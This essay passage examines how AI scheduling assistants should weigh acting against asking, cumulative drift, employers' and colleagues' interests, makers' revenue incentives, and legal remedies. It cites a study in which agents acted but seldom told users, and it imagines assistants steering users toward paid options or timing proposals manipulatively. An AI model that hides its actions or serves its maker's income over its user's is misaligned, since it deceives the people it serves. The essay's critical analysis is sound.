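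Changes that involve other people are hard to undo even when the software has an undo button. The button can move a meeting back to Tuesday at two, but by then somebody may have given away the room or arranged childcare for Wednesday. The models in Pochampally's test mostly did not account for these effects. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, but letting other people see the result made almost no difference for most of them.

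Private changes are easy to undo only before the scheduled time. If the assistant moves a student's Thursday evening writing session, the student can move it back before Thursday evening, but only if they notice the change. Suppose an unwanted move does 1 unit of harm if the student spots it in time and 10 units otherwise. If the student spots 80% of unwanted moves, the average harm is 2.8 units, and the assistant should be 82% sure the student wants a move before making it. If the student spots half, the average harm is 5.5 units, and the assistant should be 91% sure.

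*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that agents act more readily when an action can be undone, but tell users little afterwards. In one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An undo button should therefore come with a notice that the assistant has acted. A history page like Copilot's may not be enough if the user never opens it.

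The rule also depends on the assistant's confidence matching how often it is right. Suppose it is 96% confident that the student wants the supervision meeting moved, but is right only 80% of the time at that level of confidence. Acting then loses 0.4 on average, while asking would have gained 1.1. Even Li and colleagues' trained system chose wrongly in 12% of simulated clashes, so its average accuracy would fall below a 95% threshold for acting without asking.

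An assistant can make its questions less of a burden by collecting them. If five questions in one morning message impose a total burden of 1, each imposes 0.2, and the assistant can ask whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.98. People seem to welcome help that arrives this way. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study would accept only 27% of offers of correct work that competed with what they were doing, but 98% of offers of work done overnight, even if they had to fix it in the morning. Those offers mostly involved things like documents, but most decisions about next week can also wait until morning, unlike a reply about this afternoon's meeting.

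The rule treats a question only as an interruption. If choosing is part of running one's own life, asking the nurse about her daughter's swimming gala also has value because it lets the nurse decide. When making that choice matters more to her than avoiding the interruption, the assistant should ask, however sure it is of her answer.

### Twenty-four small moves

A harder problem is that the assistant applies the rule to one change at a time. Suppose a student plans six hours of writing a week, and every working day something comes up that would fit if the writing session were 15 minutes shorter. The harm from an unwanted cut is only 0.4, less than the harm from a question, so the assistant never asks. It makes the cut whenever there is at least a 17% chance that the student would want it. If each new week starts from the shortened plan, the writing time is gone after 24 cuts, or just under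 five weeks.

The total loss under the rule is 9.6, even if the student wanted none of the cuts. But a student who has stopped writing may miss the June deadline, a loss that could easily be 40. Fifteen minutes matters much more when there is half an hour left than when there are six hours left, so adding up the losses from each cut doesn't give the loss from the whole change. The student could have reversed any of the cuts but never approved the combined result. Li and colleagues likewise warn that small mistakes compound when software resolves calendar clashes.

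The meeting that moved almost 50 times went wrong in the same way. The fix was to make Friday count its earlier delays, so that each new one was harder to justify. A similar fix for priorities could be for a scheduling assistant to compare the current week with the most recent week the student approved, instead of with the previous week, and to ask the student when any activity has lost an hour. It would ask at most six questions over the five weeks instead of 24, and the first would come after four cuts, when the student still had five hours of writing left.

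*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to plan over time. Its framework extends the assistant's options to staying silent, asking, assisting (for instance with a draft) and acting, and it judges each step partly by later consequences, including long-term benefits that the user endorses. It also keeps a separate record of what the user has permitted. Only explicit consent, a change in its scope or its withdrawal can alter that record, and no expected benefit can justify acting outside it. A student who accepted 24 shorter sessions would not have given the assistant permission to drop writing.

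That stops an assistant's authority from growing just because its user keeps clicking "accept". It doesn't stop drift within the permission the user has already given, since a student who allows the assistant to shorten sessions has allowed each cut. The framework's term for long-term value could catch the drift, but only if the assistant can estimate what six hours of writing a week are worth by June.

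Counting hours is cruder and easier to build, but it misses changes that don't affect the totals. If the assistant moves all the writing from nine in the morning to five in the afternoon, the student still has six hours but may be tired during them. Counting hours would also have missed the change when the nurse gradually stopped collecting her daughter from school, because her errands took no longer than before. The assistant could track times of day as well, but every extra measure will flag more harmless changes and produce more questions. A simpler safeguard is to show the user, once a month, the week they last approved next to their current week.

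## Who else the schedule serves

People other than the user also have a stake in the schedule. An employer may supply the assistant, colleagues have to work around the meetings it moves, and its maker has to earn money from it. Any of them can cause the schedule to differ from what the user would choose, sometimes for good reasons. Choosing only between the user's stated goals, habits and wellbeing leaves out these other interests.

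### When the employer defines focus

An employer that supplies a scheduling assistant can decide which work counts as a priority, and its idea of focused work may differ from its employees'. *Circle Back Next Week* (Ferguson and Massimi, 2024) found such a difference at a mostly remote software company. From June 2021, the company's leaders asked everyone to cancel meetings for one week a month, except those that would help get something done. They expected people to spend the time working alone on their main duties.

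Some of the 17 employees interviewed did that. Others learned a programming language or rewrote an open-source application, and said this gave them energy for their assigned work in later weeks. An assistant that booked focus time only for tasks on the company's list would have prevented this second use. The company pays for the week and has a fair claim to decide how people spend it, but an engineer who sees "focus time, nine to eleven" in her calendar may reasonably think the choice is hers unless the label says otherwise.

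Some people also gained free time at others' expense. Several managers gained little because they handled interruptions so their teams could concentrate. Some employees used the week to book meetings with executives whose calendars had opened up. Engineers responsible for urgent problems or weekly releases barely noticed a difference because meetings had never been their main obstacle. A company that gave everyone the same weekly target for focus time would be asking very different things of these people.

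In follow-up interviews, 11 other employees described how hard it was to get a colleague's attention without a meeting. When a colleague ignored several messages, one employee would book time in that colleague's calendar because "the calendar is still sacred for people". These accounts come from volunteers at one company and don't measure what they got done. Massimi also worked for Slack, whose chat software the company relied on.

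Employers may also see some of the data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) describe a usage report for administrators that can list individual users. Such a report could matter to an employee whose manager wants everyone to adopt the tool, though it doesn't imply that managers can read anyone's calendar or conversations. Workers may soon have less say in whether they adopt the tool. OpenAI's dots were off by default for large employers in September. In December OpenAI described them as on by default, although *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that this starts only when a free trial ends on 13 January.

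Office software already records how people spend some of their time. For a study of Copilot, Microsoft's researchers could measure how long each worker spent on email outside working hours and how often they joined a meeting more than five minutes late. The researchers couldn't see the content of anyone's work, and nothing in the study indicates that employers received these figures. An assistant that aims at wellbeing would add sleep and mood to such records. Before connecting a sleep tracker to an assistant at work, an employee should know whether the employer can find out why the assistant declined a late call.

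### Time taken from colleagues

Suppose an assistant moves a six-person meeting to give an engineer an unbroken morning. In this invented example, the change is worth 30 minutes to her, and each of her five colleagues loses 10 minutes rearranging their day. Whether the assistant should move the meeting depends on how much it counts other people's time:

value of moving = user's gain − λ × colleagues' loss

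The colleagues lose 50 minutes in total, so the move is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.6. An assistant that works only for its user sets λ to 0 and moves the meeting. An employer that wants the most from all six people would set it to 1 and leave the meeting where it is. Most people would probably choose a value in between, but none of the targets discussed so far includes a setting for λ.

Workplace AI has so far mostly changed the time that people control alone. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, about half of whom were randomly assigned access to Copilot for six months. The table gives average hours per week. The last column shows the estimated effect on people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

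| | Before the study | Change for everyone given access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Recurring video meetings | 2.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The changes in meeting time could all be due to chance. Regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time.

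Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of change in meetings. Copilot may have made meetings more useful, so people held more of them, which offset any time saved. Or meetings may be hard to change because a group has to agree to shorten or drop one, whereas people can reorganise their inboxes on their own. They favour the second explanation, partly because the kinds of meetings people attended barely changed. People given Copilot were also half a percentage point more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without the group's agreement.

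The researchers couldn't test the second explanation well. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it. Microsoft also supplied the tool and employed three of the four authors. Still, the result suggests what might happen once assistants can decline and move meetings, and so change a shared arrangement as easily as an inbox, without the agreement that used to slow such changes down. That could remove some pointless meetings, but it could also let each person save time in ways that leave everyone else worse off.

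*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports simulations of groups in which each user has a separate agent. One of its four settings is a fully booked clinic, where 17 to 52 callers each have an agent and some patients need an urgent appointment. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to displace a routine patient and find them another time. The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent serving all the callers. For cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

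| Model | One coordinator | One agent per caller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76% | 68% |

When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap shrank to four points or less for three of the models but stayed at 10 to 12 points for Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max. Letting the agents message each other didn't reliably help, since teams without messaging did at least as well with four of the five models. Missing information wasn't always the problem. Opus 5's agents often knew that a patient was urgent but looked for a free slot on a later day rather than moving someone already in the calendar, so the urgent patient had to wait too long.

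Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent clear rules: to act on facts from other callers, to book before ending the call, and never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit. With these rules, success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both models beat their coordinators, though the coordinators hadn't received the same rules.

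Another setting involved shared food orders, restaurant reservations and trips. One user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator met such requests about twice as often as the teams did. The user's agent almost always sent the request to the agent making the final booking, but that agent had received it before booking only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 met the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. Calendar software could easily include the same check.

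The researchers simulated these people and designed their requests to conflict, so the results don't show how often real assistants would clash. The coordinator also saw everyone's requests, which real colleagues might not accept. Someone might tell their own assistant about a hospital appointment but not want to tell one that serves the whole office. At work, the employer would probably run the coordinator, so the arrangement that wastes the least of colleagues' time could also give the employer the most control over everyone's week.

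### How the maker earns its money

A user who pays for an assistant isn't necessarily the only source of income from it, and each source rewards something different.

| Income | Current practice or plan | How it could bend a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | OpenAI includes dots in plans from $20 a month | Less frequent replanning to save computing costs, and preferences that are hard to take elsewhere |
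| Advertising | OpenAI shows ads on its Free and Go plans, which don't include dots | More reasons to open the app, and suggestions that suit advertisers |
| Commission | Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps to complete a sale | More activities that involve buying something |

The last column describes possible conduct. None of the announcements and news reports discussed here documents a case of Muse or a dot rearranging someone's time to make money for its maker.

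A flat subscription gives the maker a reason to do less for each user, since every task adds to its computing costs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI calls dots "compute-heavy" and in November began sending some of their tasks to models that use less computing power. OpenAI says its newer models are cheaper and better, so users may have lost nothing. But a user would struggle to notice if an assistant checked for clashes once a day instead of every hour, or proposed a schedule for the week without first comparing it with others.

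Advertising is a worry because the assistant knows when its user is free. A restaurant would pay more to reach a student who has an empty Thursday evening and hasn't seen a friend for weeks. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses ads based partly on the current conversation and, if the user allows it, on past chats and memories. It keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't share conversations with advertisers. Dots don't yet have this problem because they come only with ad-free plans. They would if OpenAI added them to its free plan without changing its advertising rules.

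Commission creates the most direct conflict, because the maker earns money when the user spends time in a particular way. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that basic use of Muse is free, that shopping is its most common use, and that the average purchase is over $200. Osmonbekov also notes that Muse could give Meta more influence over which sellers people find.

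Suppose the student would get 6 units of value from cooking with a friend on Thursday and 5 from eating out, and the restaurant would pay the assistant's maker a fee worth 2. If the assistant added more than half of the fee to the value of eating out, it would recommend the restaurant. Nobody would have to program this if the company kept whichever version of its assistant earned more. The fee would also make it hard for the student to tell whether the assistant had chosen the dinner for the student's sake, as Raz's conditions require.

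OpenAI has entered the same business more cautiously. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it promises a security check for every purchase. The company took no cut of these purchases at launch, according to a CNBC report relayed in Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026). But it expects people to delegate more of their buying over time, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). The security check also comes late for anyone who cares how the evening is spent, because the student approves the payment after the assistant has already ranked dinner out above dinner at home.

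### What developers promise

Two leading developers have published rules that would forbid much of this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, used to train its Claude models, says Claude should not optimise for engagement or reliance. People should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. By that standard, a student can leave travel times to Claude for years, but Claude should be more careful with a student who wants to get better at turning down committees. The constitution also says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

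OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions tell models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own, and to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. Fidji Simo, who was then running OpenAI's applications business, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that ChatGPT should deliver the most value without having to be the app where people spend the most time.

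Anthropic lets a business that builds on Claude restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against their basic interests. OpenAI generally ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. So under either company's rules, an employer could probably tell an assistant to schedule only company work. Under Anthropic's rules, though, the employer couldn't have the assistant lie to the engineer about why her reading hour had disappeared.

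These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they don't prove that the models behave that way. What a company measures may affect its products more than these documents do. Forlini describes LifeVal, an OpenAI test of how well agents do everyday jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries. LifeVal is a better measure than time spent in the app, but an agent could score well on it by booking classes that its user will later regret.

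### Remedies and their limits

A legal duty of loyalty would require the assistant's maker to put the user's interests first, much as a lawyer must for a client. It would clearly rule out recommending a restaurant because the restaurant pays a fee. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data should owe their users duties of this kind. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a firm whose profits depend on exploiting its users can't serve both. The objection seems strong for a free assistant funded by commissions and weaker for one that users pay for. A law would also have to specify whether a workplace assistant owes loyalty to the employee or to the employer paying for it. American senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would impose such duties on online services, in 2018,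 2021 and 2023, but Congress didn't pass it any of those times.

A milder remedy is to make companies disclose what their assistants optimise. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, but it applies to services that spread information to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private planner. The usual objection is that few people read disclosures, and nudges seem to work about as well on people who know about them. A sentence in the terms of service would therefore do little. A short reason on each proposal, such as "this restaurant pays us", would be harder to miss, and the student would see it while they could still choose to cook.

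Portable preferences would let users leave an assistant that served someone else, without starting again as Clockwise's customers had to. Under the EU's data protection law, people can already take data they have given one company to another. Regulators read this to include records of their activity, but not what the company has inferred. The student could take the calendar and the stated weight of 3 for the thesis, but not the weights an assistant had learned from months of choices.

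Even a complete file might not transfer well, because the same weight can give the thesis more hours under one planner's formula than under another's. Written instructions such as "no meetings after nine" would transfer better, which is another reason for an assistant to store what it has learned in plain language. A file this detailed about someone's priorities would also be valuable to advertisers and employers, so portability creates a privacy risk.

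The EU's AI Act goes furthest, and parts of it bind employers directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices or heart rate. An employer's assistant that used a fitness tracker to detect frustration could break that rule, while one that guessed from a crowded calendar probably wouldn't. The Act also classifies systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits as high-risk, and employers must tell workers before using one. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

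The Act's ban on manipulative techniques has also applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An assistant that learned to make its proposals at 5 p.m. on Fridays, when the student agrees to almost anything, might meet the first part of that test. Significant harm would be much harder to prove, because each proposal might take only 15 minutes from the thesis.
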